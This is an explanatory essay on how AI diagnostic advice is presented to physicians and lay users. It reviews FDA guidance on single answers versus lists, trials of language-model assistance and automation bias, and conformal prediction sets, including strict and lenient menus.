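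Disagreement doesn't prove error either. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's first recommendations with physicians' final ones in urgent-care visits at another online clinic. According to Ba Srada and colleagues, the two agreed in 56.8 percent of 461 visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1 percent of visits and the physicians' in 67.1 percent. The study left out cases in which the AI had low confidence. Nobody knows how many physicians had looked at the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether they considered and rejected better suggestions.

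### The American rule on single answers

In the United States, the number of answers a program shows can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device, which may require a review before sale. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms, and it must work with medical information. It must support or provide recommendations, and it must let the professional review the basis for them so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

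The criteria set no minimum number of options, but in its guidance the FDA (2022) interpreted the word "recommendations" to mean more than one. The agency reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when software provides "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". Software could therefore meet the criterion on recommendations by giving a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment.

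Two law firms objected that medicine doesn't always offer several reasonable options. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most likely. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says developers had seemed to need a list for every scenario, even where only one option was appropriate.

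The FDA (2026) issued new guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. The agency still holds that a specific output fails the criterion on recommendations, but it does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that shows several diagnoses in some cases and only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

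| Output for a health professional | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One diagnosis or treatment | Device | Device, but no enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a specific condition | Device | No enforcement in some cases, such as long-term heart risk |
| Advice for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

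Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this approach lets the agency withdraw its leniency later. They also note that the agency deleted its comparison between single outputs and lists, and moved its discussion of automation bias to the criterion about reviewing the basis for a recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

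The FDA's 2022 rule was based on the assumption that physicians think more independently when they see a list than when they see a single diagnosis. The Japanese trial gives reason to doubt this, since physicians moved towards the list just as much when it was wrong and wrote down fewer ideas of their own. Longer lists also did not prevent the loss from wrong advice in Rovira and colleagues' military simulation. A list may still be safer than a single answer. Neither the Japanese trial nor Tschandl and colleagues' experiment included a display that named only one diagnosis, so neither tested the FDA's comparison directly.

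The distinction between one and several also leaves out what mattered most in the Japanese trial, which was whether the list included the right diagnosis. Under the 2022 version, a ranked list of two and an unranked list of ten could both pass, regardless of how often they included it. In both versions, the agency recommends that makers describe how well the software did in validation studies, and a maker could report there how often its lists included the right diagnosis. Adding filler to turn one answer into a list could even be harmful, because wrong entries can displace a physician's own ideas.

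The 2026 exception avoids this problem but depends heavily on how well the software estimates when the alternatives are improbable. If its estimates are accurate, physicians will mostly see single answers that are right, but if it is too confident about an unusual patient, the physician will see one wrong diagnosis and no alternatives. The exception doesn't cover the man with chest pain because his treatment is urgent, and the agency still regulates software for urgent decisions, however many diagnoses it shows. It could cover a patient with a slower illness and misleading symptoms.

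## Physicians working with language models

When a physician uses a chatbot that runs on a large language model, her question largely decides what form the advice takes, whereas a diagnosis generator like the one in the Japanese trial shows the same kind of list for every patient. If she describes the man with chest pain and asks whether he is having a heart attack, she will probably get an answer about heart attacks. If she asks for the ten most likely causes, she will get a ranked list that may include the tear in his aorta. If she asks which findings count against her own first idea, she will get something close to evidence without a recommended diagnosis.

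Physicians choose what to ask a chatbot, which makes trials of chatbots harder to interpret than trials of lists of options. A trial that compares physicians with and without a chatbot measures the effect of access, averaged over whatever each physician asked. To compare forms of advice, researchers have to write the question themselves.

### Access to GPT-4 in 2023

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving physicians access to a language model. In late 2023, 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have been trained on them. All the physicians could use their normal reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

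For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points lower with GPT-4 to 8 points higher. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92 percent.

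Physicians using the model did far worse than the model alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that many didn't know how to question it. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians got no training, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never. Physicians who used it more than once a month gained 5 points (interval −7 to 16), while the others gained none. Physicians also chose how much to use the chatbot during the trial. Every physician whose transcript survived had tried it, though some may have asked it very little.

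Other proposed explanations are that physicians anchored on their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. The findings for and against the three diagnoses were worth up to 12 points per case, and the final diagnosis only 2. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full set of questions, so it could answer every scored part. A physician who asked it only for the likely diagnosis got help with a few of the points and had to write out the rest herself before the hour ended. The model's lead of 16 percentage points over physicians without it therefore doesn't mean that it found the right diagnosis that much more often.

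*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports a second trial by Goh's team with the same chatbot. In this trial, 92 physicians worked through five cases that asked how to manage a patient, for example which tests and treatments to choose. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than physicians without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, which may account for some of the gain. They scored about as well as GPT-4 alone.

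The two trials conflict less than their headline results suggest, since a true gain of 5 points would fit both intervals. If the difference is real, the trials' different tasks may explain it. A physician who accepts the model's diagnosis usually has to give up her own, but she can add a precaution from the model to her management plan without admitting that she was wrong. The second trial also makes it less likely that poor questions to the chatbot fully explain the first trial's result, although physicians may find it easier to ask about treatment than about diagnosis.

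### Conversations that start with a list

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) at Google tested their medical language model, AMIE, on 302 published case reports, which are unusually hard because the journal presents them as puzzles. Twenty specialists in internal medicine first listed three to ten diagnoses for each case without help. They then revised the list using web searches and reference works, either with or without AMIE. The AMIE chat window already contained the case and suggested an opening question that asked for the ten most likely diagnoses with reasons.

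| Who made the list | Right diagnosis in first place | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Physicians added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases after using AMIE, compared with 37 after searching, and dropped a right diagnosis after using AMIE in only 11. But they put the right diagnosis first about as often after a search as after a conversation with AMIE. A list of ten possible diagnoses seems to have given them more good candidates without much improving their choice among them.

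A physician who copied AMIE's ten diagnoses would have included the right one in 59 percent of cases, more often than the physicians did with their edited lists. The length of their lists doesn't explain the difference, because AMIE's list still contained the right diagnosis 59 percent of the time when the researchers cut it to the length of the physician's list for the same case. Copying would not have been good medicine, however, because a physician can't tell what to test for first from a list of ten diagnoses she hasn't thought about.

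McDuff and colleagues interviewed the physicians and offer some explanations. Physicians held on to the diagnoses they had written down before seeing AMIE's, which the study design may have encouraged. They also wanted the model to show when it was unsure. Several noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence did not support. A fixed list doesn't have this risk, but a conversation may begin with ten diagnoses and end with a detailed case for the one the physician kept asking about, which she could mistake for independent confirmation.

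These figures may also understate the gap between the physicians and a model with full information, because AMIE read only the text of each case while the physicians could also see the images and tables.

### Two opinions and a comparison

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to keep the model's help from depending on the physician's questions. An earlier version, *From Tool to Teammate*, gives the gap in Goh's first trial as the reason for the study. They set up a custom version of GPT-4 for 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently, and then the model wrote a comparison that showed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences. In one version the model gave its opinion first, and in the other the clinician did.

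Clinicians scored 85 percent when the model gave its diagnosis first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent for clinicians with conventional resources. In this arrangement, physicians see the model's diagnosis compared with their own, so they can't avoid a disagreement by not asking about it. That could explain why these clinicians gained more than the physicians in Goh's first trial, but the experiment by Everett and colleagues can't confirm it. The comparison group had no language model, so the results don't show how well the same clinicians would have done with the same model in an ordinary chat window.

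### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or a chain of reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the language model's output in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 cases. Each case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two scans. The cases came from a quiz in a medical journal, but the researchers removed the multiple-choice answers and the radiologists typed their diagnoses.

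One group had no advice. The other three saw advice that GPT-4 had written under different instructions. One saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw chain-of-thought output, in which the model reasons step by step towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

| Form of advice | How often the advice was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy against no advice (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
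|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Physicians shown the list count as following it if they gave its first diagnosis. Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved on no advice. It beat the list by 9.7 points and the single diagnosis by 7.2.

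This experiment compared a single diagnosis with a list, the comparison the FDA relied on in its 2022 guidance, and found no sign that the list was safer. Radiologists given the list were no more accurate than those given one diagnosis, and they followed wrong advice far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. They compare this with research on fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a breakdown, which found that people underestimate how much a diagram leaves out.

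That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all the cases. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases. In 4 of these, the right diagnosis was missing from the list, and the theory applies. In the other 3, the right diagnosis was second, so a radiologist who gave the first answer could have been right by choosing the next entry, without thinking of anything new. In those cases, the list worked like a single recommendation.

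The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the instruction to reason changed GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation. The step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and the first entry on the list was right in 13. By a rough calculation, those three additional cases could account for about 8 of the 9.7 points between the two groups. Radiologists followed right step-by-step advice about 91 percent of the time. When the first entry on the list was wrong, at least 63 percent followed it, so at most 37 percent can have been right. That is a difference of at least 54 points in three cases, or about 8 points when averaged over all 20.

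Spitzer and colleagues checked this using only cases where every form of advice was right or every form was wrong. In those cases, radiologists given the list were right 96 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for those given step-by-step reasoning, 90 percent for those given a single diagnosis and 78 percent for those given no advice. The researchers object that this check excludes the cases where the form could matter most. In a separate analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did best.

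The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice has a similar weakness, because the three forms were wrong on different cases. When the first diagnosis is wrong and the right one is just below it, the case may be a close call. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the diagnosis the same and vary only what surrounds it.

The model dates from early 2024. Spitzer and colleagues expect that lists could be more useful with more accurate models, and the arithmetic partly supports this. A better model would leave the right diagnosis off its list less often, but it would not help when the right diagnosis comes second unless it also ranked diagnoses better.

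### Wrong suggestions during a consultation

In the trials so far, physicians read finished cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined advice that changes while the physician is still talking to the patient. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In a randomly chosen subset of the consultations, an assistant also running on GPT-4o listened in and, without being prompted, displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask.

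Afterwards the physician named up to three diagnoses, and the gain of 10 percentage points counts all three. The gain for the first diagnosis alone was smaller (56 against 51 percent) and could be due to chance. As with AMIE, the advice seems to have improved the list of possible diagnoses more than the choice among them.

The assistant also produced suggestions in consultations where the physician could not see them, which allows an unusually good measure of overreliance. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) where the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) where it was hidden. Physicians matched hidden suggestions because they and the model tend to make the same mistakes on the same patients. So only about 17 of the 57 percentage points could come from seeing the suggestion, and with so few consultations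 even that difference might be chance.

In the same counts, when the suggestion was right, physicians agreed with it in 82 percent of consultations where they could see it and 64 percent where they could not, a difference of 18 points. Showing the suggestion therefore raised agreement by nearly the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Harada and colleagues' fixed list had a similar effect on the Japanese physicians. Physicians did better overall because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong, and there is no sign that they recognised its errors.

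The physicians without the assistant also had no reference works or internet access, unlike the comparison group in Goh's trials. McDuff and colleagues' physicians improved substantially with search alone, so any source of information might have added some of the 10 points. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

The study also reports that the assistant improved performance most in the hardest consultations, by 44 points, and worsened it in the easiest, by 8. This pattern is plausible, since a physician who already has the right answer can only do worse by changing it. But the researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted physicians did badly on it, and some of those poor results will have been bad luck. Those cases would show an improvement even if the assistant did nothing, so the true difference between hard and easy cases is probably smaller.

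Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test by planting errors in the advice. In *Automation bias in large language model–assisted diagnostic reasoning among physicians trained in AI literacy*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group got correct advice throughout, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the first, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points.

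If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. Some of this loss comes from missing correct advice rather than from being misled, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. The trial can't separate the two effects because no group worked without advice. It does show that a course on the weaknesses of language models was not enough for physicians to catch the errors. This matters for the explanation that Goh and colleagues favoured, because training may teach physicians to ask better questions and so get more from a model, but they also have to judge the answers.

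### When patients ask

People without medical training also have to choose among possible conditions, but with much less medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be causing them and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could talk to one of three language models, and a comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home.

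When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. Participants who talked to the same models named one in only about a third of cases and did no better than the comparison group. They were also no better at deciding how urgently to seek help.

Participants went wrong at two points. Some left out important symptoms, so the model had a worse description than the one the researchers had given it. And although the models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, they usually mentioned other conditions too, and many participants did not pick the right one. Choosing correctly required knowing which symptoms distinguish one condition from another, and participants had turned to the model for that knowledge.

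A physician can often rule out a wrong entry on a list by examining the patient or drawing on past cases. The physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study did this with AMIE's suggestions, but even they also removed some right answers. A lay person has mainly the model's wording to judge by. If she asks the model which suggestion fits best, the list becomes a single recommendation, which she is no better able to check.

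## Sets of options that grow with the model's uncertainty

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw a list always saw five diagnoses, whether GPT-4 had an obvious answer or was close to guessing. This was a top-k list, which shows the k answers that a model rates most likely, with k the same for every case. On an easy case most of the entries are filler, and on a hard one the right answer may fall just below the cut. A conformal prediction set varies in length. It may contain one answer when the model is confident and several when it is unsure, so a reader can tell from the length how uncertain the model was.

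### How to build a set

Conformal prediction needs a model that gives a probability to every possible answer. It also needs calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Hullman and colleagues describe the common version, which has three steps:

1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true answer from 1. A score near 0 means that the model was confident in the truth, and a score near 1 means that it had almost ruled it out.
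2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the error rate that the designer accepts. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and show each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the designer accepts an error rate of 10 percent. The threshold is the 90th lowest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the set will include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains one option. When the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it contains two.

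If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The set includes the true answer whenever that score is among the 90 lowest, which has a 90% chance of happening.

This simple score can produce an empty set when the model is very unsure. At most three answers can have a probability of 0.3 or more, and if the model spreads its probability over ten answers, there may be none. Designers therefore often use a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one, which gives longer sets on hard cases. The two experiments described below used a version of this score called RAPS, which also penalises long sets.

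### What the guarantee covers

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer in at least 90 percent of cases, or whatever share the designer chose. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model needs larger sets. It requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so a hospital that calibrates on adults can't rely on it for children.

The 90 percent is also an average, and the rate can be much lower for some kinds of patients. In the earlier invented example, the program gave the man with chest pain a 50 percent chance of a heart attack and no more than 25 percent for any other cause. With the threshold of 0.7, his set would contain only a heart attack, although he has an aortic dissection. The guarantee would still hold, because the designer accepted that the set would miss the correct diagnosis for 10 patients in 100. But his physician would see only a wrong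 diagnosis, and the short set would make the model seem sure of it.

No method can guarantee a 90 percent chance of including the correct answer in every individual case without making assumptions about the data, a limit that the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also mentions. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers still sometimes describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, and compared this to a common misreading of confidence intervals.

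The guarantee also averages over all the sets of calibration cases that a designer might have collected. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital would probably calibrate once and then use the result for many patients. In their test on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90 percent coverage, 19 percent of the calibrations on 10 cases gave coverage below 85 percent. This shortfall disappeared only at 200 cases. With 99 cases, the chance of such a shortfall is at most about 6 percent, according to a formula they quote.

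### Sets compared with lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared conformal sets with top-3 lists, using 450 online participants. The three tasks were to name everyday objects in photos taken from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, to pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants chose from 10 or 20 possible answers. For each task, a third of the participants had no aid, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The models were CLIP for the photos and versions of RoBERTa for the text.

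The researchers set the error rate so that sets and lists would contain the right answer about equally often, and in the test cases their rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. Neither display showed probabilities or the model's ranking. The table gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.

| Task | Accuracy of the model's top answer | Average set length | Lists against no aid | Sets against no aid | Sets against lists |
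|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Only the 0.3 for lists on the object task could easily be due to chance. Sets therefore improved accuracy on all three tasks, and by more than lists did. People with sets were also clearly faster than both other groups on the names task, but there was no clear difference in speed on the other two.

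No participant saw only the model's top answer, so the trial can't show whether a set is better than a single recommendation. The model alone did better than people with sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, people averaged 59.1 percent with sets and 55.4 percent with lists, but always accepting the model's top answer would have scored about 67 percent. On the object task, even people without aid did better than the model.

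Sets had the largest advantage over lists when they contained a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient procedure whose sets averaged 2.77 options instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 percent. People did about as well as before on sets of the same length, but fewer sets had only one option. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing a single recommendation when the model is confident. The FDA's 2026 exception similarly allows a single recommendation when the alternatives are highly improbable.

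The screen in the emotion task told participants "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the options, which applies an average to each case. People then chose from the set 92 percent of the time, but an acceptance rate doesn't show whether they rejected the set when it lacked the right answer. The average also obscured the model's poor recognition of some objects, including bandages and batteries, on which people tended to do worse with sets than with no aid.

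### Ordinary and distorted photos

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a single recommendation among its conditions. In the study, 600 Americans labeled photos, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They had no aid, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95 percent. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence scores, while the set was ordered by confidence but showed no scores. The model was a Wide Residual Network, a type of image classifier that predates current language models.

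Each person labelled 16 photos. Four were ordinary, and the researchers had distorted the other 12 with blur, artificial snow or artificial frost, so that they no longer resembled the calibration photos. Half the photos were easy for the model and half were hard. The table shows the groups of photos for which the paper reports accuracy with all three kinds of advice.

| Photos | Top ten include the right label | Set includes it | Average set length | Accuracy with single answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with set |
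|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 100% | 90% | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 100% | 100% | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 60% | 90% | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 20% | 90% | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Across all ordinary photos, people did worse with sets than with the model's top answer or top ten. The first row is an exception, though its uncertainty ranges overlap. The top ten contained the right label for about 98 percent of these photos, so a set could hardly include it more often. Some sets were much longer than ten, and with those people had to search through many wrong labels without scores to guide them.

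Distortion reversed this for the hard photos. The model spread its probability more thinly over the labels, so the procedure included more of them, and the sets still contained the right label for 9 photos in 10. The list always had ten labels and often left out the right one.

Coverage held up because the distorted photos made the model unsure, not because of the guarantee, which doesn't apply to photos unlike the calibration photos. If the distortion had made the model confidently wrong, the sets would have been short and missed the right label. The 90 percent figure also comes from a hand-picked selection of ten photos per group, and Zhang and colleagues report coverage nearer 80 percent in other selections they tried.

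The last row also shows that a list of options can do harm. People without aid labelled 52.2 percent of these photos correctly, so sets made no difference. The single answer was wrong for nine of the ten photos and lowered accuracy by 11 points, but the top ten lowered it by 22. This is probably because people who saw one obviously wrong answer looked for another. About 60 percent of those with a single answer said they had explored other labels, against less than 30 percent of the other two groups with advice. This supports Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that a list can look complete and stop people from thinking of other answers.

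Over all 16 photos, people were right 41 percent of the time without aid, 63 percent with a single answer, 64 percent with the top ten and 66 percent with sets. These averages depend on the mix of photos, and few real systems would receive sets of images in which three-quarters were distorted.

The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Cresswell and colleagues' sets were shorter than the lists and contained the right answer about as often. On the ordinary photos, Zhang and colleagues' sets were often longer than the list but contained the right answer no more often. On the hard distorted photos, the sets were longer still but contained the right answer much more often than the list did. A set should therefore help when it is shorter than a list with the same coverage, or when it covers enough extra cases to make up for its length. Long sets are more likely when there are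 many possible answers. For the ordinary photos that Zhang and colleagues held back for testing, more than half of the sets had at most one label, but about one in twenty had more than 100.

### Is there a best way to use a set?

Hullman and colleagues argue that it is unclear how someone who wants the best average result should use a conformal set. With accurate probabilities, she can calculate the expected harm of each action and choose the action with the lowest. She can't do this with a set, because it doesn't include how likely each member is.

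They describe several ways people might fill this gap. Suppose the man's set contains a heart attack, a clot in the lung and an aortic dissection, with 90 percent coverage. One physician combines the set with how common each cause is. Using the figures from the earlier example, she gives a heart attack about 73 percent and a dissection about 2 percent. Another treats the three as equally likely, so a dissection gets 33 percent. A third ignores the probabilities and avoids any treatment that could be disastrous for one of the three. Each approach is defensible, but the first physician might start anti-clotting drugs, while the third would scan his aorta.

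In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39 percent of participants given sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, and about 23 percent said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether the set contained it.

Hullman and colleagues also argue that sets can help only people with partial knowledge of how symptoms relate to diseases, and that the benefit depends on what they know. Someone who knew the relationship exactly would learn nothing from a set, and someone who knew nothing about it would have no reason to be in charge of the decision. A physician who has examined the patient may also know things that the model doesn't, and neither the guarantee nor the model's probabilities account for them.

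They don't conclude that designers should give up on sets. People often misuse probabilities too, for example by treating 80 percent as certain, and seeing several answers may lead these people to consider more possibilities.

A month before the critique, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) had addressed part of it in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They consider a cautious person who wants a result she can count on with, say, 90 percent probability, rather than the best average. They prove that she should choose the action whose worst outcome, across the answers in the set, is least bad. A well-designed set contains all the information she needs. Hullman and colleagues accept that this goal may suit medicine but point out that it won't suit every use. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the rule to choices such as treatments, with a separate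 set of likely outcomes for each action.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that the cautious rule ignores whatever the set leaves out. They propose choosing the action with the lowest value of

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it)

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. Take the man whose set contained only a heart attack, and measure harm in invented units. Giving the drugs at once costs 10 if he is having a heart attack and 500 if he has a dissection. Scanning him first costs 30 if he is having a heart attack, because of the delay, and at most 40 otherwise. The cautious rule compares 10 with 30 and gives the drugs. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 10 + 0.1 × 490 = 59 for the drugs and 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 31 for the scan, so the physician should scan him first.

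Their proof assumes that each patient's set has a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer, which no method can guarantee in general. They also tested the rule with ordinary conformal sets, and it made fewer critical mistakes than the cautious rule on tasks that included medical diagnosis. But in these tests the rule chose the action, and no person was involved. To apply the rule, a physician would have to think of the dissection herself, because the formula needs the worst loss from any diagnosis outside the set.

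One could also reply that sets help people regardless of the theory. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites both experiments as evidence that sets help, but accepts Hullman and colleagues' point that the practical impact of these methods lags behind the mathematics. Both experiments tested members of the public on everyday images or text, so they provide little evidence about experts.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users. One always recognises the right answer if the set contains it, so her accuracy depends only on coverage. The other picks an option from the set at random, so every extra option lowers her chance of being right. Real people fall somewhere between. With the longest sets in Zhang and colleagues' table, people were right 51 percent of the time, while random picking would have been right about 1 percent of the time and perfect recognition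 90 percent. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people's choices with those of both simulated users, instead of searching for the coverage level that works best in one experiment.

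## Systems that limit people to the options shown

The experiments on conformal sets used lenient menus, which let people give an answer that wasn't in the set. A designer can instead use a strict menu, which accepts only the options shown. If a hospital's software accepts only the diagnoses on its list, a physician who suspects a tear in a patient's aorta can't record it unless it is listed.

### When a ban on leaving the menu helps

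With a strict menu, the chance of finding the right answer off the menu falls to zero, so the person is wrong in every case the menu doesn't cover. In return, nobody can leave a menu that contains the right answer, which is always a mistake if only one answer is right. If people otherwise choose as before, the ban improves accuracy when

C × a × b > (1 − C) × q

As in the earlier formula for menus, C is coverage and q is the chance of finding an answer that the menu lacks. The variable a is the share of people who leave a menu that contains the right answer, and b is the chance that they would pick that answer if they had to stay.

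Suppose a model's menu contains the right answer in 90 cases out of 100. People choose an answer outside the menu in 5 percent of those 90 cases, and would have been right in 80 percent of them had they chosen from the menu. Banning outside answers therefore gains 3.6 right answers. If people find the right answer in 10 percent of the cases where the menu lacks it, the ban also loses 1. If the menu contains the right answer in only 60 cases, and people find 30 percent of the missing answers, the ban gains 2.4 and loses 12. A ban therefore suits a model whose menus usually contain the right answer and whose users rarely find it when the menu doesn't.

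Limiting people to the options shown could make their decisions less accurate when the model is poor. For one group of photos in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the top-ten list contained the right label only 20 percent of the time, but people who saw the list were right 30 percent of the time. At least a third of their right answers must have come from outside the list, and a system that restricted them to it would have ruled those answers out.

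Conformal sets often contain a single answer, so a system that limits people to the set makes many of the decisions itself and gives them a choice only when the model's uncertainty is high.

### Strict and lenient menus for labelling photos

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed strict menus, which people must choose from, because people are bad at judging when to trust an aid. Good results from a lenient menu depend on people knowing when to leave it. The designer of a strict menu can control how often it makes people fail by setting its coverage, which is how often it includes the correct answer, but higher coverage generally means a longer menu.

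To find that balance, the designer has to predict how people will choose from menus they have never seen. The method bases its predictions on the mistakes people make without help. Suppose people looking at blurred photos of cats say "cat" 70 percent of the time, "dog" 20 percent and "bear" 10 percent. If the menu offers only cat and dog, the method predicts that they will be right 70 / (70 + 20) = 78 percent of the time. It assumes that removing the bear doesn't change the ratio of "cat" to "dog" answers. In simulations based on people's real unaided answers, the system cut mistakes by about 80 percent, but nobody had used it.

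In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 distorted photos, each showing one of 16 things such as a dog, a truck or a clock. The menus of possible labels came from VGG-19, an image classifier that was right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people without help. In the strict version of the system, participants could choose only from the menu. The lenient version encouraged them to do so but added an "Other" button that let them give a different label.

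The strict version was more accurate at every coverage level worth using. The two versions gave similar results only at coverage levels so low that the system often showed no options, which left everyone free to choose.

To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of answers that people gave with the lenient version. People found the right label outside the menu less often than they gave a wrong label when the menu contained the right one. This is consistent with the idea that letting people choose outside the menu did more harm than good, but it doesn't prove it, because the second count includes people who picked a wrong label from the menu. Requiring them to choose from the menu would not have prevented those mistakes. For a better comparison, the second count would include only people who chose a label outside a menu that contained the right one.

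The results also depend on who was choosing. The participants were members of the public who had the same photos as the classifier. For experts with information that the model lacks, q would be higher and a ban would do more harm.

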